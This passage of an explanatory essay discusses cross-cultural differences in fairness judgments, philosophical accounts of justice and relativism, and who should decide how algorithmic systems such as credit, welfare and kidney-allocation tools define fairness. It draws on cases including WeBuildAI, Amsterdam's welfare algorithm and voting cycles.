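Adults differ more widely. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. University students usually offer between 40% and 45%. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports on games played by 564 pairs in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with at least a day's wages at stake in each game.

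| Group | Average offer | Offers refused | Related custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20, all invented by the researcher | Crews divide whales by detailed rules |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters give their meat to other households |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | A gift puts the receiver in debt |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | People share partly for fear of gossip and exclusion |
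| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Families live largely independently |

No society's players generally behaved as the selfish model predicts, but behavior varied a great deal between societies. Two features of a society accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers: how much people gain from working together, and how far they take part in markets and larger communities. Players' age, sex and wealth explained little.

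The Au sometimes refused offers of more than half, which would seem absurd to an American student. Henrich and colleagues suggest that a large unsolicited gift creates an obligation the receiver may not want. An American who turns down an expensive present from a supplier may have the same motive. The Au may therefore share a value with people who behave quite differently, but differ from them about what obligations a generous offer creates.

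An offer in this game also reflects both generosity and fear of refusal. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reports a second round with 2,148 people in 15 populations, including a game in which the second player could not refuse. Average offers in that game still ranged from 26% to 47%. They were higher where households bought more of their food, and this measure accounted for 52% of the variation between populations. The correlation does not show that markets make people fair. An anonymous gift of cash is also a narrow test, since someone who gives little to a stranger may share everything with relatives.

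### One ranking, two different systems

People in a single country can disagree enough to want different systems. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 329 Americans about a program like COMPAS that helps courts decide on bail. Respondents rated how fair it was to use each of eight facts about a defendant, from 1 to 7. Overall, they rated the current charge and the adult criminal record as largely fair to use, juvenile offences as less so, and age, sex and race as unfair.

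Conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals, with a gap of about one point between the most conservative and most liberal respondents. But the political groups ranked the eight facts in almost the same order. People who had attended a bail hearing were at least 0.7 points more doubtful about juvenile records than those who had not. Age and education made no clear difference, though the sample was younger, more educated and more liberal than the country as a whole.

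People who agree about which facts are fairer than others may still disagree about which ones a program should use. For two such respondents in the study's baseline group, similar except in their politics, the statistical model implies a rating for juvenile misdemeanours of about 3.4 from the very liberal one and 5.0 from the very conservative one. A program that used only facts rated above the scale's midpoint of 4 would leave out juvenile misdemeanours for the first person and include them for the second.

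### Concepts, contests and kinds of goods

The philosopher John Rawls described this mixture of agreement and disagreement in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by distinguishing the concept of justice from particular conceptions of it. People with rival conceptions can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. They disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, but the distinction also applies to a credit score, where equal selection rates and equal error rates are parts of rival conceptions of fairness. Wenzel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who calls fairness in machine learning "a placeholder term for a variety of normative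 egalitarian considerations".

W. B. Gallie's essay *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) explains why some of these disputes never end. People use concepts such as art, democracy and social justice to praise an achievement that has several parts. They can reasonably rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change what counts, so each side can support its use of the word with good arguments. Fairness meets these conditions well. It less clearly meets another of Gallie's conditions, that all sides look back to an example whose authority they accept, because no automated system has that standing.

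In part of the COMPAS dispute, the two sides were using one word for two quantities, so that part was not a contest of this kind. Once the quantities had separate names, the remaining question was which matters more, and that question does fit Gallie's description. Gallie did not conclude that all answers are equally good, because he thought an argument could give a person a rational ground for changing sides even if it would not convince everyone.

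Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) argues that the fair way to distribute a good depends on what it means to a society, so medical care should go to the sick and prizes to those who deserve them. In Walzer's view, injustice arises when success in one sphere brings advantages in another, as when a rich patient pays to jump a queue. Jon Elster's *Local Justice* (1992) examined how institutions actually allocate things such as kidneys, university places and redundancies. Elster found that the principles they use differ between fields and countries, and sometimes between institutions in the same field.

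Both books fit the comparison of the seven cases, but a strict version of Walzer's idea doesn't easily explain why American rules differ for livers, lungs and kidneys, which are all donated organs that keep people alive. The patients and doctors in Dallas knew what a kidney meant to the people waiting for one, but disagreed about who should get it.

Walzer accepted that justice is relative to a society's shared meanings, and used caste as an example. If everyone in a village truly believed in the doctrines behind caste, unequal shares would be just by the village's own understanding, though a visitor could still argue that the doctrines were false. Walzer thought that when people disagree about these meanings, a just society must give them a way to express their disagreement. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that the powerful do much to shape what a society appears to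 believe. Dalits have long rejected the doctrines that rank them lowest, so "the Indian view" of caste depends on which Indians are counted.

### From disagreement to relativism

Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies differ in their basic moral views and would still differ if they agreed on the facts. The 60-country experiment supports a modest version of this claim. Disagreement doesn't show that no view is better than another. People once disagreed about what causes cholera, and some of them were wrong. In the seven cases, some answers were worse by standards that everyone involved accepted. One was the race-adjusted kidney formula, whose effects the transplant network's board voted unanimously to undo.

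A relativist can reply that evidence eventually settled the dispute about cholera, but more evidence about Nora and Ruth would not settle the one about kidneys. J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977) adds that people's ways of life explain their moral views better than any insight into moral truth. On this account, people probably approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. The results of the bargaining games fit this account well. If whale hunters learned to divide things generously by dividing whales, it is hard to say what would make their idea of a fair offer the correct one.

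However, groups that follow the same principle can behave differently because their conditions differ. Under a rule that people should share what they produce together, a whaling crew would have to share a lot and families who farm alone would have to share little. The Norwegian and Chinese responses to luck are much harder to explain this way, because the participants faced the same choice.

Relativists can best defend their view by making a weaker claim. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong argues that more than one morality can be adequate, though not all are, because a morality has to help people live and cooperate. A relativist of this kind can condemn untouchability while denying that there is a single correct formula for allocating kidneys. This position is hard to refute. Many of its opponents could also accept that some conflicts have no single best answer, since even objective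 values may be impossible to rank precisely. The two sides would then differ very little on how to design a system.

Normative relativism holds that people should not judge others, or interfere with them, by standards they don't share. The previous claims don't establish this. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that the position is inconsistent, because if no moral standard holds everywhere, neither does the rule that outsiders should never interfere. The rule is also hard to follow. A bank that wants to respect local standards in an Indian town still has to choose between those of an upper-caste manager and those of a Dalit applicant.

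### What a shared minimum can decide

Rawls's concept suggests that people with different conceptions might at least accept that a decision-maker should give reasons and should not treat people worse for arbitrary traits. There is real agreement on both points. American and European credit laws contain both requirements, and China's rules for chatbots also ban discrimination. In the bail survey, the model's estimated rating for using race is about 1.1 out of 7 for a very liberal respondent and 1.8 for a very conservative one.

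The word "arbitrary" hides some of the disagreement, because people differ on what counts as arbitrary. The Finnish tribunal and American credit law, for example, differ on scoring people by age. Someone who believes that caste reflects a person's worth would not call it arbitrary. Agreement between laws is also agreement between governments, which may not share their citizens' views.

Under the minimum, the toy lender may not take ten points off every woman's score or refuse people without saying why. The minimum does not settle whether the lender must replace its job-length rule with an equally safe formula that refuses fewer women. It also does not settle the choice between equal selection rates and equal true positive rates, the measures that the two hiring companies used. An engineer could use the minimum to reject some designs, but would need a more detailed conception of fairness to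 choose among the rest.

### Whether explanation is relative too

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation answers a "why" question, which always contains a contrast. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate the apple rather than another fruit. The applicant with an income of £40,000 and two years in the job, whom the toy lender refused, could likewise mean several things by "why".

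| What the applicant wants to know | A true answer |
|---|---|
| Why me, when a colleague with the same salary got a loan? | The colleague has been in the job for five years and scored 65. |
| Why now, when I would have got a loan last year? | You earned £35,000 then, but after ten years in your old job you would have scored 85. |
| Why do years in a job count at all? | In the lender's records, people who stayed longer in their jobs repaid more often. |

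These answers are all true, and the lender could give every one of them, whereas fairness measures often cannot be satisfied together. The main limits on giving several explanations are the reader's attention and, where the lender wants to keep its formula secret, how much it is willing to reveal. It is therefore harmless to say that a good explanation depends on its purpose, much as the distance to a town depends on where the traveller starts.

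A false explanation is also a bad one, whatever its purpose. The officials who blamed a complex algorithm for their vaccine list misled doctors, patients and engineers alike. Cultures may still prefer different kinds of explanation, although nobody has tested this directly for AI.

The harder disagreement is about which questions a person is entitled to have answered. American law doesn't require a lender to explain why a fact counted, and most of the English jurors would have let a hospital give no explanation at all in exchange for greater accuracy. People can mean the same thing by "explanation" and still disagree about these rules, because they differ over what a lender or a hospital should have to tell the people it makes decisions about.

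## Who should decide: experts, regulators, companies or affected people

American lawmakers decided what lenders must tell applicants they refuse, and officials in Amsterdam decided how to compare wrongful investigations between groups. Experts, regulators, companies and affected people all claim the right to make such choices. Each claim relies on a fact about the claimant and a principle that makes this fact a reason to let them decide.

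| Claimant | Fact | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | They know best what each measure does and which one is right | Those who know best should decide |
| Legislators and regulators | They answer to citizens with equal votes and must justify rules in public | Rules that bind everyone should come from a process that treats everyone as an equal |
| Companies | They know their systems and can change them quickly | Those who can act well and in time should decide |
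| Affected people | They bear the consequences and know the harms | People should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them |

### Experts

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the usual argument for rule by experts, or epistocracy, in three premises: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two premises, for example by calling politics a matter of taste. The American philosopher David Estlund instead rejects the third.

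Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, describes the inference that people should have power because they know more as the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than the patient, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its power needs another justification, which Estlund thinks must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. The view that one's own race should rule others doesn't qualify, but doubt that a particular group of experts knows best may well qualify, even if it is mistaken. In an earlier exchange on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund used this argument against giving economists extra votes.

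In the kidney case, Clive Grawe, the traffic engineer who objected in Dallas, could have accepted every estimate the experts made and still denied that they had the right to choose the rule.

In a reply that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that ignorance is a reason to deny people power over others, not that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. This is a better argument, because a city councillor who confuses the false positive share with the false positive rate could vote for a rule that does the opposite of what they intend. But experts could advise councillors before they vote, as expert witnesses did for the English jurors, which is a milder remedy than handing the decision to statisticians.

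Experts also disagree. In the COMPAS dispute, a defendant could have found qualified people on both sides. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens in a diverse society either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains authority over everybody.

Expertise still matters on Estlund's account. If fairness to the participants were all that counted, a city could choose its fairness measure by tossing a coin, which treats everyone equally because no one influences the result. Hardly anyone would accept that. People accept jury verdicts, including some wrong ones, partly because trials are much better than chance at finding the truth. A good procedure for choosing a measure should likewise tend to find good ones, which requires people who can say which measures conflict and whom each would harm. Their advice has limits, however.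 Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. To predict the effect of a welfare algorithm, a statistician would also have to know what investigators do with the cases it flags.

### Legislators and regulators

A bank might explain its credit model to an applicant it has refused, only for the applicant to reject the values built into the model. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, argues that neither side's standards can settle the dispute alone. The bank's explanation would be a formality if its own standards always prevailed, but anyone with unusual views could block a sound system if the applicant's did. Binns turns to public reason, the idea that rules binding people who disagree need a justification all reasonable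 people could accept.

Public reason requires people to justify decisions without appealing to a private creed. A landlord could not defend a tenant-scoring program that favours one religion, and a member of that religion could not complain if programmers removed the bias. But public reason often leaves several options open. For example, a reasonable person can defend either equal selection rates or equal error rates. Letting an elected body choose between them has the advantage that every voter counts equally.

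Binns argues that operators should have to justify each system through public reason, even if laws already contain society's shared standards, because legislators cannot foresee how a system will develop and because having to justify it makes its operator state its goals and limits. A bank might discover this way that it had told its model to maximise profit without setting any limits on how.

People also have less equal standing in practice than in principle. People without Dutch nationality cannot vote in Dutch parliamentary elections, though they were one of the main groups in Amsterdam's fairness tests. Between elections, companies have more money and a stronger motive to lobby than scattered applicants do, and a regulator may come to serve the industry it supervises, a problem known as capture. The American credit regulator dropped the effects test with industry support, although most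 public comments opposed the change. Capture could explain that decision, but so could officials sharing the president's view of the law.

The same episode shows how an election can undo a long-standing rule. Reversal alone is a weak objection, since democratic power is acceptable partly because its decisions can be reversed. It is more troubling when a president can do through an agency what Congress has not voted for. A definition written into legislation, like the EU's, is harder to remove, but any mistakes in it also last longer.

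Legislators often do not decide what fairness should mean. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that policy documents on AI give little guidance on choosing between competing kinds of fairness and so "abdicate the responsibility of setting priorities among values". The EU's AI Act gives little such guidance on bias. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called in September for an AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. A new regulator could coordinate better than existing ones, but Parliament would still have to tell it what to do when two kinds of fairness conflict, or let it choose.

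### Companies

There is a strong practical case for letting companies decide. They hold the data, often notice faults first and can change a program within days, whereas rewriting the American kidney rule took more than a decade. Every system also needs some definition of fairness on the day it starts, even if no legislature has supplied one.

A company gains or loses money depending on how it defines fairness. *Negotiating AI fairness* (Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas, 2025) gives the example of loans, where a bank may want an impartial system while its clients want it to consider their personal circumstances. The clients' version would probably cost more to run. The maker of COMPAS also had an obvious reason to prefer the fairness measure on which its score did well.

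Defenders of letting companies decide can point to competition, which is a reasonably good check on chatbots because a user who finds one slanted can switch to another. It works badly for hiring tools and risk scores, because the customer is the employer or the court, and the person being judged has no choice of product.

A company with a conflict of interest can still make good decisions. OpenAI's refusal to let its models write personally tailored political messages, for example, protects the people who would have received them. But outsiders need enough information to tell a decision like that from a self-serving one. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that both counterfactual explanations and transparency leave people dependent on experts and officials. An applicant who learns that £50,000 would have been enough, for instance, still cannot judge the formula. Pamuk wants explanations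 that help the public scrutinise those in power.

Companies' knowledge is a better reason to give them duties than to give them the final say. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. A legislature could choose the test for a hiring tool and make the developer responsible for carrying it out.

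### Affected people

The all-affected principle holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, supports it by arguing that people without a say are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can barely control.

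Affected people also know things that designers miss. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm meant to make school start times in Boston fairer by reducing racial disparities. The algorithm overlooked constraints that mattered to the people affected, and after they protested, the city did not adopt it.

The principle is much harder to apply when somebody has to list the voters. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether every interest counts or only important ones, and whether a person must be actually, probably or possibly affected. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, points out a circularity, since who is affected depends on what the group decides, and what it decides depends on who is in it. Avoiding this requires including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could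 mean giving almost everybody a vote on almost everything.

The kidney rule affects many groups, including patients on the waiting list, patients whom no hospital has listed, living donors and people whose kidneys will fail in ten years. Their stakes are unequal, so a principle based on being affected might support unequal votes. An alternative is to give a say only to people who are subject to a rule. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct this idea sympathetically before raising problems with it. It includes fewer people, but it would exclude a pupil in Nairobi whose chatbot changes because of an American order on government purchases.

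Even if it is unclear exactly who counts as affected by a system, some cases are clear, such as welfare applicants in the case of Amsterdam's algorithm.

Affected people may need someone to speak for them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) brought municipal staff together with ombudsmen and civil society groups, which it chose because they protect citizens from harm by public services. An ombudsman who handles hundreds of complaints can see a pattern that no single applicant could, but hears only from people who complain. Amsterdam's Participation Council included welfare recipients, which made it harder to dismiss as a group of outsiders.

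### A food charity whose stakeholders' models vote

WeBuildAI is an attempt to let affected people set an algorithm's priorities directly. Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff chose who received each donation by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving but tends to favour wealthier areas, where many donors are.

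The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. A couple who worked together counted as one. Participants received $10 an hour. All were white except one, who was Asian.

First, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, poverty rate, size, recent donations and a few other facts. Software then estimated how much weight the participant gave to each fact. Suppose one person's answers imply that a recipient gains a point for every 5 percentage points of poverty and loses a point for every 10 minutes of driving. A shelter 40 minutes away in an area with 50% poverty would score 10 − 4 = 6. A pantry 10 minutes away in an area with 20% poverty would score 4 − 1 = 3, so the model would rank the shelter higher.

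Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and later chose between those rules and the model the software had learned. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. One shelter director kept his rules although they matched 76% of his later answers, compared with 90% for the learned model, because he thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions. The method could also change a person's priorities. One staff member stressed travel time when comparing recipients but poverty and income when writing rules.

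For each donation, all 23 models rank the eligible recipients. The Borda rule, a voting method, combines the rankings by giving a recipient one point for every recipient ranked below it. A human dispatcher sees the twelve highest-scoring recipients, with each group's average ranking, and makes the final choice.

Votes were weighted by role, as all but one of the participants who discussed the question thought they should be. Their average answer gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations (shelters and pantries) 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. With three staff members and eight recipient representatives, each staff member had about five times the influence of each recipient representative.

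Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's actual choices | The participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
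| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more to poorer areas without longer drives. The simulation checked opening hours and the type of food, but did not account for whether a recipient would have accepted a donation or a volunteer would have driven it. Choosing recipients at random produced even less inequality (32), so the algorithm's achievement was to spread donations out while favouring need. The study did not compare the algorithm with one that staff or researchers had designed alone, so the better results may have come from using a consistent formula, whoever wrote it.

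The evidence that people learned from participating is more direct. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. Participants generally considered the algorithm fair, though one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

The clients who receive the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that they knew little about the process, that the charity lacked their contact details, and that staff at shelters and pantries represented their interests. The researchers planned to include clients later. Until then, the project is evidence that organisations involved in a service can share control of it, but much weaker evidence that the poorest people it affects can share it too.

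*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using the same voting method for AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, but does not implement it. It also mentions weighting decisions by contribution, which would favour people with the resources to build models over people who are only affected by the results.

### Three measures and no majority winner

The Borda rule always produces scores, which can hide that a group has no settled preference. Suppose a city asks three blocs of equal size to rank three fairness measures for a hiring program.

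| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community groups | Equal selection rates | Equal error rates | Equal reliability |
| Job applicants | Equal error rates | Equal reliability | Equal selection rates |
| Employers | Equal reliability | Equal selection rates | Equal error rates |

Community groups and employers prefer equal selection rates to equal error rates. Community groups and applicants prefer equal error rates to equal reliability. But applicants and employers prefer equal reliability to equal selection rates. So whichever measure the city adopts, two thirds of the people would prefer a specific alternative.

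The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Holding the votes in sequence produces a winner but doesn't remove the cycle. If the city first votes between selection rates and error rates, selection rates win and then lose to reliability. If it starts with error rates and reliability, selection rates win in the end. The measure left out of the first vote always wins, so the official who sets the order chooses the result. The Borda rule gives a three-way tie here, and giving employers slightly more weight would make equal reliability win.

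The result of the Borda rule can also depend on which options are listed. Suppose 60 people rank the measures as the community groups do and 40 rank them as the applicants do. Equal error rates win with 140 points to 120 for equal selection rates, although 60 people prefer equal selection rates to equal error rates. If the city removes equal reliability, which nobody ranks first, equal selection rates win by 60 to 40.

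The example proves that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every individual's ranking is consistent. A city that reports "what residents want" should therefore say how it counted their preferences. The example does not prove that cycles are common or that public choice is meaningless. Every reasonable method would reject a fourth measure that everyone ranked last, for instance. The example also gives no reason to prefer experts or regulators to the public, because a board of three officials with the same rankings would have the same cycle.

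Majority votes don't produce cycles when people can place the options on one line and each prefers options closer to their favourite. Suppose three equal blocs want expected survival to decide 0%, 20% and 50% of kidney allocations respectively. The 20% option beats 0% with the votes of the last two blocs, and beats 50% with the votes of the first two. Asking people how much weight to give one principle is therefore less likely to produce a cycle than asking them to choose between three unrelated formulas. Cycles can return when people set several weights at once, as in the planned single score for kidneys.

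### Accountability for reasonableness

Counting votes also lets a majority win without answering anyone's objection. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, makes this complaint about research that lets people vote on which facts a program may use. (This is not David Wong, who wrote about relativism.) Wong proposes a procedure called accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for health care, where no budget can cover every treatment. Since people will not agree on the right answer, the procedure sets four conditions under which the losers should still accept the result as fair:

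- **Publicity:** decision-makers publish the choice and the reasons for it.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms everybody can accept, would consider relevant.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it.
- **Regulation:** a public body makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

Wong adds to the first condition that the public must learn in plain language which groups gain and lose. An organisation that cannot explain this would have no legitimate claim to use the measure. Applied to three of the earlier cases, the conditions give different results:

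| Condition | Amsterdam's welfare algorithm | The American kidney rule | The EU's draft standard on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Partly: a public register, but elected councillors heard late | Largely met: the formula and simulations were public | Not met: a provider's chosen measure goes to the authorities |
| Relevance | Partly: the city heard welfare recipients but did not resolve their main objections | Largely met, though patients outside the list had little say | Doubtful: the provider need not persuade applicants |
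| Revision and appeals | The city stopped the pilot, but a flagged applicant could not clearly learn why | Met: the network later corrected waiting times | Weak: applicants cannot see the choice they would challenge |
| Regulation | Internal checks, then a vote by the city council | Federal oversight | Public authorities, once the duties apply |

The kidney rule does best, but it took ten years to develop. In *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that the public needs legal standing and access to an organisation's documents to contest its algorithms. Without such access, the right of appeal in the last column would be of little use.

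Critics of Daniels and Sabin object that "fair-minded" has no clear definition, so whoever runs the discussion can exclude awkward arguments. Wong prefers an alternative from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers look for the option most acceptable to the people who will like it least. This focus on those with the most to lose would have counted against the life-years plan, because the plan disadvantages older patients. But it provides no way to compare the years a young patient would lose with the years an older one has already waited.

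A procedure built on giving reasons also favors people who are good at arguing. Wong acknowledges this and suggests making room for stories and other ways of speaking. Grawe's objection in Dallas, for example, was relevant even though it was largely the story of how he had looked after himself.

### Token participation and the case against democratising AI

An organisation can invite people to a workshop, ignore them and advertise the workshop as proof of fairness. Gibin and colleagues discuss this "participation washing" and describe four levels of involvement:

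| Level | What participants can do |
|---|---|
| Consultation | Help to improve the experience of using a system |
| Inclusion | Have their values built into its design |
| Collaboration | Decide on its features |
| Ownership | Take part throughout and decide what it is for |

WeBuildAI comes close to collaboration, since participants set the weights, but the researchers selected the list of facts and the charity had already decided it wanted an algorithm. Amsterdam's Participation Council got several features removed but could not change the system's purpose. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that current projects vary widely and lack shared principles, so the public can learn very little from the word "participatory" alone.

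*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) notes that voting gives a clear answer when the options are clear, but can have bad results when power is very unequal. Indian sanitation workers, for instance, might not feel free to vote against tracking devices in front of their supervisors. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when organisations keep consulting people without changing anything.

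Token participation is a reason to demand more influence or proof of influence. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a public budget, offers one kind of proof. Citizens help define the algorithm's goals, and each participant then gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their share. An organisation that consults people without giving them a vote could at least publish their objections and its answer to each.

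Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the whole idea of involving more people more deeply in more decisions about AI. The five objections fare differently in the cases:

- **The demand has weak grounds, because many decisions about AI don't need this kind of legitimacy.** That is plausible for a program that recommends songs. It is much less so for one that sends investigators to people's homes.
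- **It duplicates existing institutions.** Parliaments and agencies do exist, but they can't debate a system they haven't heard of, as Amsterdam's councillors found.
- **It takes resources, and this creates injustice.** The kidney meetings favoured people who could travel, and eight of the 23 participants in WeBuildAI dropped out after the early sessions. Paying people helps, as the English juries did, but does not give a single parent a free week.
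- **Participants overlook moral problems.** In the kidney debate, almost everyone overlooked geography for ten years. The experts overlooked it too, so this is a reason for outside review of any process.
- **It is the wrong remedy for the injustices behind the demand.** Putting Dalits on a lender's panel would not give a woman without a phone access to credit. It might still stop the lender from treating her brother's calls as hers.

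Himmelreich would rather make existing public administration more democratic. Zimmermann and three co-authors argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025) that eight common arguments against democratizing AI seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. The two positions differ less in practice than the titles suggest. Both sides would get much of what they want if, for example, a city required its council to approve every risk-scoring system after hearing from the people to be scored.

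### Legal minimums, local choices and the right to refuse

Experts, regulators, companies and affected people are good at different things, so many proposals divide the decisions among them. *The Right to AI* suggests that combining common standards with local autonomy might keep participation meaningful on a larger scale. For example, a national law could set a minimum, and a city, hospital or community could choose among the options that meet it.

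The stricter the legal minimum, the less choice it leaves. If Dutch law had capped the gap in false positive rates between nationality groups at 5 percentage points, Amsterdam could not have relied on its preferred measure alone. The city wanted to equalise false positive shares, which on the first model's figures would have meant false positive rates of 34% and 26%, a gap of 8 points. A cap of 10 points would have allowed this. Under either cap, the city would have had to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications to calculate the rates, which would have subjected some innocent people to an investigation.

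The minimum matters most to local minorities. If an Indian town could choose all its own rules, a higher-caste majority might choose ones that shut Dalits out. A ban on caste discrimination that no local vote can remove protects Dalits from this. But national majorities can be prejudiced too, so courts have to be able to enforce the minimum against both local and national majorities.

Choosing among measures doesn't help people much if they don't want the system at all. *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that abstaining can be a form of participation. An individual right to abstain is easy to grant but often weak. None of Amsterdam's welfare applicants used this right, perhaps because they agreed with the system, overlooked the option or feared that refusing would look suspicious. A community right to refuse would let a group reject a system for all its members.

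The case for a right to refuse a system is clearest when the system monitors or ranks one group for someone else's benefit and few people would be harmed without it. The trackers on Indian sanitation workers are an example. The case is much weaker when a system allocates scarce goods. If older kidney patients could veto any rule that reduced their share, younger patients could do the same, and hospitals would still need some rule for allocating the next kidney. Refusing a new system also leaves the existing process in place, which in Amsterdam meant biased caseworkers.

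A limited version avoids some of these problems. A recognised group of affected people could, by refusing a project, suspend it until elected representatives had debated it and voted in public. The Participation Council advised Amsterdam to stop in March 2022, a year before the city's councillors heard of the algorithm. Under this rule, its advice would have forced councillors to answer the welfare recipients' objections and vote then.
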